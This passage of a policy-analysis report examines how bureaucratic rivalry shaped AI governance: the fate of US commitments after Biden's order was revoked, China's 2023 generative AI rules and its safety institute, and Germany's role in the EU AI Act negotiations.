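| Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | Voluntary agreements | The institute | Part of the institute's | Good | Continued |
| Nuclear-risk evaluations, since April 2024 | Voluntary partnership | National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | No public figure | Very good | Continued |
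| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | White House memoranda required by statute | Office of Management and Budget | Little | Good | Rewritten |
| International network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Nonbinding joint statement | The institute | Part of the institute's | Fair | The US remained a member |
| Declarations at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, 2023 and 2024 | Nonbinding declarations | White House and State Department | None | Good for State | Not renounced, but the US refused to sign a new one |

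The table leaves out the 2024 talks with China in Geneva, which lapsed, and declarations on military AI.

### The order goes, and its products stay for review

Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of taking office, along with 77 other actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The document gives no reasons that concern AI. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, so once Trump won, a forecaster could have predicted it from that promise alone, and knowing what the Commerce or Energy departments thought of the order would not have helped.

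The company reports ended with the order, which had required them. Commerce had proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have required regular reports, but had not finalized it.

Agencies had more influence over what happened next. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order required White House advisers and agency heads to review everything the government had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a policy of "global AI dominance". A program could therefore continue unless a reviewer found that it conflicted with the policy, and the reviewers included the head of the agency that ran it.

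Some of the rules for agencies' own use of AI survived in revised form. Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise two of Biden's memoranda to fit the new policy. The replacements, issued in April 2025, kept chief AI officers and extra safeguards for high-impact uses. Congress had required such guidance by law, so the White House could rewrite it more easily than drop it.

### The institute loses the word "safety"

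No law established the US AI Safety Institute. According to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, it existed to support the duties that Biden's order had given Commerce. Those duties ended on January 20, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February.

The AI Safety Institute did have some support in Congress. Two Democratic and two Republican senators had praised its first $10 million, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. It had also become useful to companies. By the order's first anniversary, the Department of Commerce counted about 280 members in its safety consortium.

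On June 3, 2025, more than four months after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept the center inside NIST and gave it the lead on voluntary testing agreements and unclassified evaluations of national security risks. It also gave the center a new task, opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. In the statement, Lutnick complained that governments had used security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

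The list of dangers changed too. In his order, Biden had asked companies for test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real events, and the possibility that a model could copy itself. CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. These examples were not exhaustive, but they omitted self-replication and were mainly dangers that security agencies already recognized.

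Observers disagreed about whether the institute had survived. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of its core mission under another name. Carvao (2025) thought the new name marked a move away from long-term risk and public accountability, toward speed and competition. Both are partly right, because the government kept a body that tests frontier models but changed its reasons for testing them.

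The center's funding and continued testing work support MacKenzie's reading. According to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), Congress again set aside $10 million for the center, out of $1.85 billion for NIST. IFP, a think tank, put the center's fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million, including that year's share of a loan from a federal technology fund. The testing agreements also remained in use. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers access to its safety filters' scores and being in daily contact with them at critical times. Anthropic had an interest in describing the relationship favorably, but the details suggest that the work was real.

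### Abroad, a refusal and a quiet membership

At the Paris AI Action Summit on February 10 and 11, 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States refused to sign, and Vice President JD Vance used his speech to warn against excessive regulation. If foreign ministries favor declarations, the State Department should have wanted to sign, so either it did not want to or it lost the argument within the government.

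The US refusal to sign the statement is weaker evidence about its position on AI safety than it may seem. Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit and had its own institute for testing models, also declined to sign, partly because it thought the text did too little to address national security. The statement would have required little of its signatories. The Trump administration also never formally withdrew from the declarations that the Biden administration had signed.

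The United States stayed in the international network of institutes, which it had launched in San Francisco and first chaired. By the end of 2025, the network had dropped "safety" from its name, and Britain was coordinating it. Membership gave Trump's officials a place to argue for American standards, which was one of CAISI's new tasks. Membership also attracted much less attention than signing a statement at a summit.

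### Nuclear tests in a nuclear agency

The NNSA's work with Anthropic changed least. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the agency's experts were testing the Claude 3 Sonnet model in what Anthropic believed was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. By the end of that year, the partnership was backed by Biden's executive order and by a national security memorandum that called for classified tests. Trump revoked the order and told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda, but the tests continued.

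The National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA) work with Anthropic had expanded by August 2025, seven months into Trump's second term. *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (Axios, 2025) described the tool that came out of it. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons, written so that people without clearances could read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. In a test on artificial conversations, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of those about weapons and flagged no harmless ones, but in real use it flagged some innocent discussions of news from the Middle East.

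Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was already the NNSA's job, and hardly any other agency had the classified information needed to test for this danger. Commerce's plan for CAISI avoided a clash because it gave the center the lead only on unclassified tests and did not list nuclear weapons among its examples. The bureaucratic-politics model would predict roughly this outcome for a task that one agency wanted and no other contested. Allison's organizational process model would predict it equally well, since the NNSA kept doing what it had done the year before. The tests also required nothing of companies that hadn't volunteered, so Trump had little reason to object.

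The serious threat came a year later, from a quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the NNSA's partner. In February 2026, Trump told all agencies to stop using the company's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing every contract with Anthropic and every use of its products (Salem 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The order may have allowed the evaluations to continue, since testing a model for dangers is not obviously the same as using it, but it is unclear whether they outlasted the review. An agency's enthusiasm for a program probably does little to protect it once the president has turned against the partner company.

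### What the survivors had in common

Host agency, funding and fit with the host's work don't distinguish the commitments that survived from the one that ended. The company reports ended and the institute survived, though Commerce hosted both. The summit declarations had no funding, yet nobody renounced them. Fit with the host's work looks important in the nuclear case, but the reports also suited Commerce reasonably well.

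Legal form only partly explains which commitments survived. Trump could end Biden's executive order with a signature, but Lutnick could have closed the institute almost as easily. Executive orders can also stay in force after the president who signed them leaves office. Lawrence and colleagues checked two orders in late 2022, both of which Trump had signed in his first term and Biden had left in force.

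The best way to distinguish the commitments that survived from those that didn't is by whether they put a legal duty on AI companies. Only the reporting requirement did, and it was the only commitment that clearly ended. The others were voluntary for companies or applied to the government itself. This favors the leader-dominance model, because Trump had campaigned against regulating AI. But the model can explain only part of what happened, because Trump's views made it predictable that he would revoke the order but didn't determine whether Commerce would close the institute, cut its funding or give it other work.

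Public attention explains which commitments survived almost as well as how burdensome they were. The executive order had been a campaign issue and the Paris summit drew worldwide attention, while few voters had heard of the testing agreements or the network. This pattern would fit Krasner's argument that agencies get their way on matters the president neglects. The two explanations are hard to tell apart here because the most burdensome commitment was also one of the best known.

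Disputes between agencies had little effect on which commitments survived. For prediction, it was useful to know about individual agencies, especially whether each had its own reason to continue. A forecaster could have learned this in January 2025 without identifying any disputes.

### Missionaries inside and outside

*Ideas, Bureaucratic Politics, and the Crafting of Foreign Policy* (Drezner, 2000) examines what happens to new bodies built around an idea after the politicians who created them leave office. Drezner calls these bodies "missionary" institutions. Their staff agree on both the goal and the way to reach it, and they try to keep competing goals out. Drezner distinguishes surviving, which means staying intact and still promoting the founding ideas, from thriving, which means that government policy follows those ideas.

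He argued that a body's place in the government forces a choice between protecting its ideas and spreading them. An insulated agency controls its own budget, hiring and promotions, so it can hire people who share its ideas and will resist a hostile president. But other agencies distrust it and ignore its ideas. An embedded agency sits inside a larger organization that controls its staff and money. It is more likely to lose its founding ideas, but if they survive, it can change the larger organization's routines and win over colleagues.

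Drezner's example of an insulated agency was the Peace Corps, which John F. Kennedy founded in 1961 to send American volunteers to poor countries. Richard Nixon wanted to destroy it quietly. Between 1969 and 1976 its budget fell by about half after adjusting for inflation. Nixon merged it into a larger agency, and one of his appointees made staff attend courses meant to change their approach to development. Surveys before and after the courses found no real change in the staff's beliefs. But the Peace Corps had never had much influence on other agencies. In its first ten years, American development aid did not go disproportionately to poorer countries, although the Peace Corps would have wanted it to.

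The embedded case was the State Department's human rights bureau, which dates from 1977. Although Jimmy Carter supported the bureau, diplomats withheld cables from it and passed over its staff for promotion. Ronald Reagan's officials then narrowed its definition of human rights by removing economic rights such as food and shelter. Yet most studies found that American aid followed human rights conditions more closely under Reagan than under Carter. Drezner credits this partly to the bureau's annual reports on each country. Embassies had to assign diplomats to write them, and those diplomats met local activists and came to take human rights seriously.

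Both bodies held up better under hostile presidents than a simple leader-dominance model would predict, but the human rights case is less convincing than it looks. Under Carter, the government voted against development loans on human rights grounds 34 percent of the time for left-wing countries and 31 percent of the time for right-wing countries. Under Reagan, the figures were 31 and 4 percent. The version of the human rights idea that spread was the one Reagan could use against communist states. Drezner also mentions the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency as a possible counterexample to his argument. Its independence should have helped it survive, but the government merged it into the State Department in 1999.

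The AI Safety Institute was embedded in NIST, which controlled its budget, and a commerce secretary could rewrite its mission in a press release. Drezner's argument predicts that such a body would probably lose some of its founding ideas under a hostile administration, and the institute did. But Drezner expected much of the pressure to come from the host agency's own officials. Here it came from Lutnick and Trump, and there is no sign that NIST's scientists wanted to get rid of the institute. Leader dominance therefore explains the renaming at least as well as Drezner's argument does.

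The institute also had less legal protection than either of Drezner's examples. Congress had passed a law for the Peace Corps and had required the human rights bureau, but it had only funded the institute. An independent AI safety agency might have kept its ideas longer, but creating one would probably have taken a law, and that law might have protected the agency more than its independence did.

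Drezner (2019), in *Present at the destruction*, found that Trump's first administration was better at weakening existing foreign policy agencies than at reorganizing them to serve its own aims. CAISI is a small exception, because Commerce gave it new aims in 2025 and kept it running.

If Drezner is right, CAISI could become more influential under Trump than the institute was under Biden, provided other agencies get used to working with it. Commerce's 2025 plan had CAISI develop evaluation methods with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. Joint tests could build that familiarity, as the annual reports did for human rights. Commerce's part in the 2026 model reviews suggests this may be happening, although alarm over Mythos might have produced the same result even if CAISI had not won over other agencies.

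### How much one transition can show

One transition can't establish which feature protects a commitment. Suppose that exactly one of seven commitments ends, and a researcher tests features that each belong to only one of the seven. A feature picked at random has a one in seven chance of belonging to the one that ended. If the researcher tries five unrelated features, the chance that at least one matches by luck is 54 percent (1 − (6/7)⁵). The institute, its testing agreements and its place in the international network all depended on the same decision by Commerce. If they count as one case, five cases remain and the chance rises to 67 percent.

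The link between burdens on companies and repeal deserves more confidence than this arithmetic alone justifies, because Trump's stated views gave a reason to expect it beforehand. The evidence that fitting the host agency's mission helped commitments survive is much weaker and comes mostly from the NNSA. A better test would compare all 78 actions that Trump revoked on his first day with the Biden orders he left in place. Researchers would first record which items in both groups burdened companies, which had money from Congress and which gave an agency work it already did.

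## How do rivalries among Chinese agencies shape China's AI rules?

Xi Jinping has led China for as long as it has regulated AI, so researchers cannot use a change of leader to separate his influence from that of his agencies. But the balance among the agencies changed in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, when economic planners gained a say in rules that the internet regulator had been writing. The rules then became softer, though there is only partial public evidence on whether the planners caused this.

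### Who does what

China has no single AI regulator. The table draws on the map of the bureaucracy in Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* and on Asia Society's profiles of the officials involved.

| Agency | Usual work | Part in AI policy | Who stands above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Controlling online content | Drafts and enforces most binding AI rules | The Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, under Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi |
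| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning | Informal coordinator since 2023, and leads the "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy | Vice premier Ding Xuexiang formally, and vice premier He Lifeng through his allies there |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial policy | Sets industry standards, and its think tank CAICT tests models | Vice premier Zhang Guoqing |
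| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy and funding | Led early AI plans and ethics principles, and advises leaders on long-term trends | The Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, under Ding |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Diplomacy | Represents China in talks on AI governance | The Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Policing and intelligence | Enforce cybersecurity rules and look for cyber vulnerabilities | The Party's security bodies |

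The armed forces follow AI through a separate chain of command.

The Party commissions hold most of the political power but seldom write rules. The ministries, the CAC, and the NDRC issue almost all of China's AI regulations, while the bodies above them give direction and approval. The CAC is both a state regulator and the office of a Party commission. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. If an agency's job predicts its views, the CAC should care most about the political content that AI systems produce, and the NDRC about growth.

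These agencies have competed for years. The government created the CAC in 2014 to regulate online content, and it later expanded into cybersecurity and data through what the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, calls "technocratic land grabs". In April 2018, the CAC and the broadcasting regulator separately summoned managers of Toutiao, a news app whose recommendation algorithm worried the Party. The CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator then permanently banned another app from the same company, ByteDance. If it did so to avoid being outdone by the CAC, as Carnegie's account implies, competition for authority made enforcement harsher.

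Agencies also lose power to one another. In 2023, a new data agency under the NDRC took over some of the CAC's power over data. Its first director came from the CAC, perhaps as part of a compromise. The science ministry led an early push for mandatory ethics reviews of AI research, but MIIT took the lead on the final regulation in 2025. Outsiders can see these results but not the arguments that led to them, and Sheehan warns that any account of the rivalries is partly informed speculation.

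### Fragmented authoritarianism

The main theory of bargaining inside the Chinese state is fragmented authoritarianism. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg set it out in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of energy decisions, including those about the Three Gorges Dam. They argued that authority below the very top is divided among ministries and provinces. Bodies of equal rank can't give each other binding orders, so a project needs the agreement of every body whose cooperation it requires. If officials can't agree, they pass the dispute up to a leader who can settle it.

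The theory of fragmented authoritarianism is close to the bureaucratic-politics model, but it gives more weight to formal rank, which outsiders can look up. In 2009, Andrew Mertha extended the theory to include journalists, activists and officials from weaker agencies, who had sometimes changed Chinese policy on dams by exploiting divisions among stronger agencies. In *State, Society, and Market*, Chen and Xu cite work that applies the theory to AI. They argue that companies and public concerns also shape the rules.

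Other scholars think Xi has centralized power so much that the theory no longer describes how important decisions get made. He has strengthened the Party commissions, and he personally decided to cancel the stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group in 2020. On this view, agencies compete mainly to carry out what Xi wants, as the leader-dominance model predicts.

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) found few signs that Xi had managed the AI rules in this way. State media had not described him as directing the rules, as they often do with policy in other areas. The rules also lacked the uncompromising approach to trade-offs typical of his interventions, and many provisions came from scholars and think tanks. Sheehan concluded that Xi sets the direction and can reject what he dislikes, but leaves the details to others. This resembles Krasner's exception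 for matters a president neglects.

Power over AI may also be both centralized and fragmented. Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design" because Xi has spread responsibility for AI among several senior leaders who can check one another. If so, he could end any dispute but would have a reason to leave some unsettled. Agencies would probably have the most influence when he has said little or asked for conflicting things.

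### The generative AI rules of 2023

On April 11, 2023, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI under its name alone. Seven agencies issued the final version three months later. DigiChina's translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), and AGORA's translation of the final version, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), show the changes.

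| Subject | Draft, April | Final text, July |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of products, and services to the public | Services to the public only |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take "effective measures" to improve data on these points |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
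| Forbidden output | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers must stop it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Suspension or termination, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension, with no fine |
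| Political content | Must reflect socialist values | Must uphold socialist values |

MERICS's *China's censors back down on generative AI* ranks the rules among the most heavily amended in the CAC's history. But some demands grew: Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, read the final text as requiring companies to give inspectors actual training data and algorithms, while the draft required only descriptions.

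The CAC kept the parts closest to its mission, which covered political content, registration and the assessment of services that might sway the public. It gave up most of the requirements that would have burdened research and industry. The final text also promised support for chips, computing power and shared data, which are mainly the work of other agencies. This outcome could reflect a bargain in which each agency protected what it cared about most, or the choice of a single government that wanted to catch up with the United States without giving up censorship. The text alone can't show which model is right.

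The timing is more informative.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 | The CAC publishes its draft |
| April 28 | The Politburo, a group of 24 senior leaders, calls for the development of general AI |
| Early May | Xi urges the country to seize the opportunities of AI |
| May 10 | The period for public comment ends |
| May 23 | The CAC approves the final version |
| May 30 | A meeting headed by Xi calls for better security governance of AI |
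| July 10 | The CAC and six other agencies issue the rules |

A published account of a Politburo meeting promoted general AI for the first time, according to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. Xi returned to the subject within two weeks, according to Che's *Chinese leader Xi Jinping urges country to seize opportunities in artificial intelligence*. So the leadership had signaled a change of priorities before the CAC approved its revision, and the planners' name appeared on the rules only afterwards. This slightly favors the view that the softening began at the top, but the evidence is weak because agencies consult each other before they sign, and the text may have changed between May and July.

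China's leaders may have brought in the planners at the NDRC to help carry out their own new priorities. According to Sheehan, the leaders were alarmed by the gap with American AI after ChatGPT appeared, reconsidered the balance between control and development, and apparently told the NDRC to coordinate AI policy. A forecaster would also have found the leaders' views easier to use than the NDRC's new role, because the Politburo's statement was public in April, whereas the government never announced that role.

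Xi's wishes still left room for bargaining. The April and May statements asked for both innovation and protection from risk, and the meeting on May 30 urged officials to "safeguard political security", as reported in AP's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for beefed-up national security measures*. Knowing that the CAC would remain in charge could have helped a forecaster predict that the political clauses would survive and the training data requirements would weaken.

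Companies and scholars also pressed for changes. A later study by the Carnegie Endowment describes public roundtables and articles against the draft, and quiet lobbying by Baidu, which had just released a chatbot. The study also offers a simple unitary-actor explanation, that China tightens control of technology when it feels strong and loosens it when it feels behind. In 2023, youth unemployment was above 20 percent and new American export controls threatened China's supply of advanced chips, so this pattern would have predicted softer rules without any information about the agencies. The pattern has been less helpful since early 2025, when DeepSeek's success restored confidence in the technology while the economy remained weak.

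The CAC may also have softened the rules partly because it changed its mind, not as a concession. Carnegie's researchers suggest that officials came to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media because a forbidden answer reaches one user instead of millions.

### What the signatures show

The NDRC is the second signatory of the 2023 rules, right after the CAC, but once it had signed, it would probably have come second whatever its influence. The ministries appear in the order in which the State Council, China's cabinet, customarily lists them, and the NDRC comes before the ministries of education, science, industry and public security on that list. Analysts still often cite its position as evidence of its rise, and Carnegie's researchers say that officials measure influence partly by the order of signatures.

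The fact that the NDRC signed at all is better evidence. The CAC usually drafts a rule alone and adds other agencies at the end, to secure their support and help with enforcement. It had done this with its rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and synthetic media in 2022, but the NDRC signed neither. The NDRC has also tried to make it standard practice to assess the economic effects of new regulations. If a rule must pass that assessment before it is issued, the NDRC could have something close to a veto. It is unclear how often the NDRC has stopped or changed a rule this way.

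### What the CAC enforced

Eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings with the CAC by September 4, 2023, less than three weeks after the rules took effect. There were 64 filings for generative AI services that year and 238 in 2024. TC260, a standards committee linked to the CAC, wrote detailed technical requirements, and special CAC teams audited how models answered politically sensitive questions.

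This is to be expected when an agency implements rules it wrote, wants the work and has done something similar before. The CAC already had a registry for recommendation algorithms, although its officials reportedly showed little understanding of the technical details when they first met companies about it. They could learn on the job because no other agency was trying to take over the registry.

The number of filings measures activity but not how much safer the models became. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Zhang (2024) argues that the 2023 rules and local AI laws offer the public little protection and do more to enable the industry. On the available evidence, China has kept its promise to register and check public AI services, but those checks have focused on political risk.

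### A safety institute that nobody owns

In November 2023, Britain invited China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models. According to CSIS, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led China's delegation. When the United States prepared to host a network of such institutes a year later, foreign contacts told China that it would need one to be considered for an invitation.

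Several groups wanted to become that institute. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe new bodies in Beijing and Shanghai and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy were competing to control it. The network met in November 2024, but China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared only in February 2025, at the Paris AI Action Summit.

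CnAISDA is an association of existing organizations, including Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two bodies under MIIT. One of the MIIT bodies, a center for industrial development called CCID, has little connection to AI safety and may be there to represent industry. Every member kept its own work. This arrangement fits well with Allison's prediction that agreements would be easier to reach when they left the major players' power intact.

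Its form has other possible explanations. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organizations, so a government may choose this form because it is cheap and quick. China's leaders may also have wanted a representative abroad without creating a body that could slow companies at home. Nobody has published evidence of which agencies made bids or what each one offered, so the competition is a plausible but unproven cause of the form and the delay.

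CnAISDA has few duties within China. As of mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had separate staff, research teams or a budget, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA did not test models, although several of its members did. Its website was only in English, and its English name put safety before development while its Chinese name reversed the order. Singer and colleagues thought the NDRC might be its sponsor, and Sheehan later reported hearing that it was. If so, the NDRC gained a body that has little power over others.

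China's delegations to the summits are poor evidence about which ministry was winning. According to Sheehan, China sent Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier who oversees MIIT, to Paris. Asia Society says that a vice minister of science represented China there. Both may have attended, in which case the vice premier would have outranked the vice minister. Sheehan notes that Chinese leaders thought their invitation to Bletchley had come at the last minute, while the one to Paris came early and was addressed to the top leader. The Paris summit was also less concerned with safety. Any of these differences could explain why China sent a more senior politician to Paris than to Bletchley, even if the science ministry had not lost influence.

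### From forbidden content to loss of control

For most of its history with AI, the CAC understood safety as "content security", meaning control over what people could read and watch. In September 2024, TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 and CNCERT, a cybersecurity body that also works under the CAC, released Framework 2.0 on September 15, 2025. It covers AI-enabled cyberattacks, the use of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and the possibility that people lose control of AI systems. It also introduces a way to grade risks.

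The CAC had a bureaucratic reason to widen its concerns. In 2023, Sheehan predicted that its leading position might become harder to defend as AI policy moved beyond online content. The CAC had just lost some power over data, and the NDRC had begun to coordinate AI policy. By setting standards for extreme risks, the CAC could claim responsibility for them before another agency did. If this was its motive, rivalry between agencies made a safety commitment more likely, but no public evidence shows that CAC officials thought this way.

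The Party leadership had also asked for such work. In July 2024, two months before the framework's first version, the Central Committee called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". That decision may have prompted the framework or endorsed work already under way. Xi then urged new laws and better monitoring of AI risks at a Politburo study session in April 2025, recorded in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The session may have influenced the second version, but it came seven months after the first.

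Scientists probably contributed as well. In 2021, an expert committee under the science ministry asked developers to ensure that people always stayed in control of AI. Its chair, Xue Lan, later helped found CnAISDA, along with the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has warned that advanced AI could eliminate humanity. Mertha's version of fragmented authoritarianism allows for such people, who can take an idea from one part of the state to another without having authority over either. A forecaster who looked only at the CAC's interests in 2021 would have had little reason to expect it to write about loss of control.

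The framework lists risks and recommends responses, but it is not binding. The most visible sign that the state is keeping this commitment is its work on standards. TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety and uses the framework as its plan for batches of new technical standards. There is less evidence of testing or enforcement. Asia Society judged in 2026 that China still had no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. This is China's version of the expertise-authority gap. The CAC can hold up a public service, but much of the skill in testing for extreme risks is in CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other organizations outside the CAC.

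Voluntary standards have led to binding rules in China before. In early 2019, the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a committee, led by CAICT, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The committee wrote pledges, technical requirements and tests. Binding rules on algorithms followed at the end of 2021, and rules on synthetic media in November 2022. If work on loss of control took as long, counting from the first framework in September 2024, binding rules would arrive between the summer of 2027 and the summer of 2028. This forecast rests on only two cases, and the CAC can act within months when a new product alarms it, as it did with the generative AI rules.

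### The missing AI law

In June 2023, the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a national AI law. Sheehan thought a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024. The government instead delayed the plan and kept adding narrower rules. By April 2026, Zhang Linghan was presenting China's preference for targeted rules over a single law as a strength (*Progressive AI regulation*, 2026).

The bureaucratic-politics model is a good explanation for the delay. A comprehensive law would have to settle which agency is responsible for each part of AI, and the State Council and the national legislature would have to approve it. The CAC can issue a narrower rule with a few co-signers without settling those responsibilities. But Carnegie's researchers connect the delay to the leadership's wish to help companies catch up, which would explain it even if no agencies disagreed over responsibility.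 No public account identifies an agency that blocked the law. Xi called for new laws in 2025, and no comprehensive law followed within a year, though he may have been content with smaller steps.

Regulators have continued to issue narrower rules. In March 2025, they adopted requirements to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. On April 10, 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules for AI services that simulate human companions. According to the University of Cologne, these rules treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. Neither set of rules required the agencies to agree on who should control AI policy as a whole. A forecaster who wants to know whether China will require tests for dangerous capabilities should therefore watch for changes to the CAC's registration process, which could come well before a national law.

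## Does rivalry inside the EU explain what it enacted and what it delayed?

The EU passed the kind of comprehensive AI law that China has put off, although it has much less central authority. It is not a state, and no leader can settle a dispute among its members. The European Commission proposes laws, and both the elected Parliament and the Council of ministers from the 27 national governments must approve them. The leader-dominance model therefore applies mainly inside the member states, where a president or chancellor can try to set the national position.

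Divisions inside the EU are easier to observe than those in Washington or Beijing, because the Commission publishes its proposals and the Parliament publishes its amendments and votes. But the final bargaining takes place in trilogues, closed meetings of negotiators from the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. Commission departments also settle most of their disputes before the Commission publishes anything. The best evidence therefore concerns national ministries and parliamentary committees.

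### Germany argues about general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by what people use it for. The Parliament and the Council later added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The Parliament wanted binding duties for every developer of these models, which officials then called foundation models.

In November 2023, less than three weeks before the last trilogue, the three largest member states, Germany, France and Italy, objected. Their joint paper, quoted in Rinke's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology. Developers would publish model cards, which describe a model and how it works. They would face no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France,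 Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

The governments of France, Germany and Italy together came close to having a veto. The Council passes most laws by a qualified majority of at least 15 states with 65 percent of the EU's population. The three countries have almost half the population, but blocking a law takes at least four states, so they needed one more.

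The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), the minutes of a committee that questioned officials five days after the trilogue, shows that the three countries' paper began at a meeting of their economy ministers in Rome. The whole German government then agreed on the text. This fits the hypothesis that economic ministries resist rules that might slow the use of AI. An explanation based on parties fits less well, because Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, was a Green, and the Greens were not the party most hostile to regulation.

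The final deal included something each side wanted. All developers of general-purpose models have legal duties and can be fined for violating them, as the Parliament wanted. The strictest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The codes of practice, which would spell out how to comply, are close to what the three governments had asked for, but the fines are not. Franziska Brantner of the economy ministry told the committee that the paper had made a very noticeable difference, while an opposition member thought that most of it had been left out, though both had political reasons to say so.

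Brantner also said that Germany had never wanted to keep these models out of the law. But Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) had reported in November that the three countries opposed regulating them by law. Officials may describe their goals more modestly once they know the result.

The officials told the committee that the ministries had worked together very well. The economy and justice ministries had led the negotiations. When an opposition member said that the digital ministry had played no part, its minister, Volker Wissing, replied that he had represented Germany on AI at the G7 and that coordination was close. Six weeks later, Wissing was holding up Germany's approval of the Act. His party, the business-friendly Free Democrats, opposed the compromise, while the Social Democrats and Greens supported it. Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (January 29, 2024) reported that the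 chancellor's office had to step in.

Wissing gave way the next day. *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act* (Ersen, Rinke and Chambers, 2024) reported that he claimed, without giving details, to have won improvements for small and medium-sized businesses. On February 2, all 27 governments approved the text, according to Germany's economy ministry (BMWK, 2024).

The German dispute was already visible in 2023, when the main opposition parties complained in a Bundestag question that disagreement among ministries was weakening Germany in Brussels. A forecaster would have done better to ask who could block the Act than to take the dispute as a sign that it would fail, a prediction that would have been wrong within days. Wissing's ministry did not lead on the law, and Germany could not have stopped it alone.

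It is also unclear whether this was a dispute between agencies or between parties. Each party in a coalition government runs its own ministries, so a dispute between ministries is usually also one between parties. The justice ministry is a small test, because a Free Democrat ran it too. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reported that the justice ministry joined the economy ministry in announcing Germany's yes vote. Even under the same party, a ministry that had spent months negotiating the text may have been more willing to accept it than one that had not.

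### The liability directive

The AI Act is meant to prevent harm. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI liability directive, to help people who had already been harmed. Someone suing over damage caused by AI often can't find out how the system worked, so the directive would have let courts order the company to hand over technical documents. If the claimant proved the other elements of the case, the court could also have presumed that the company's fault caused the harm, unless the company showed otherwise.

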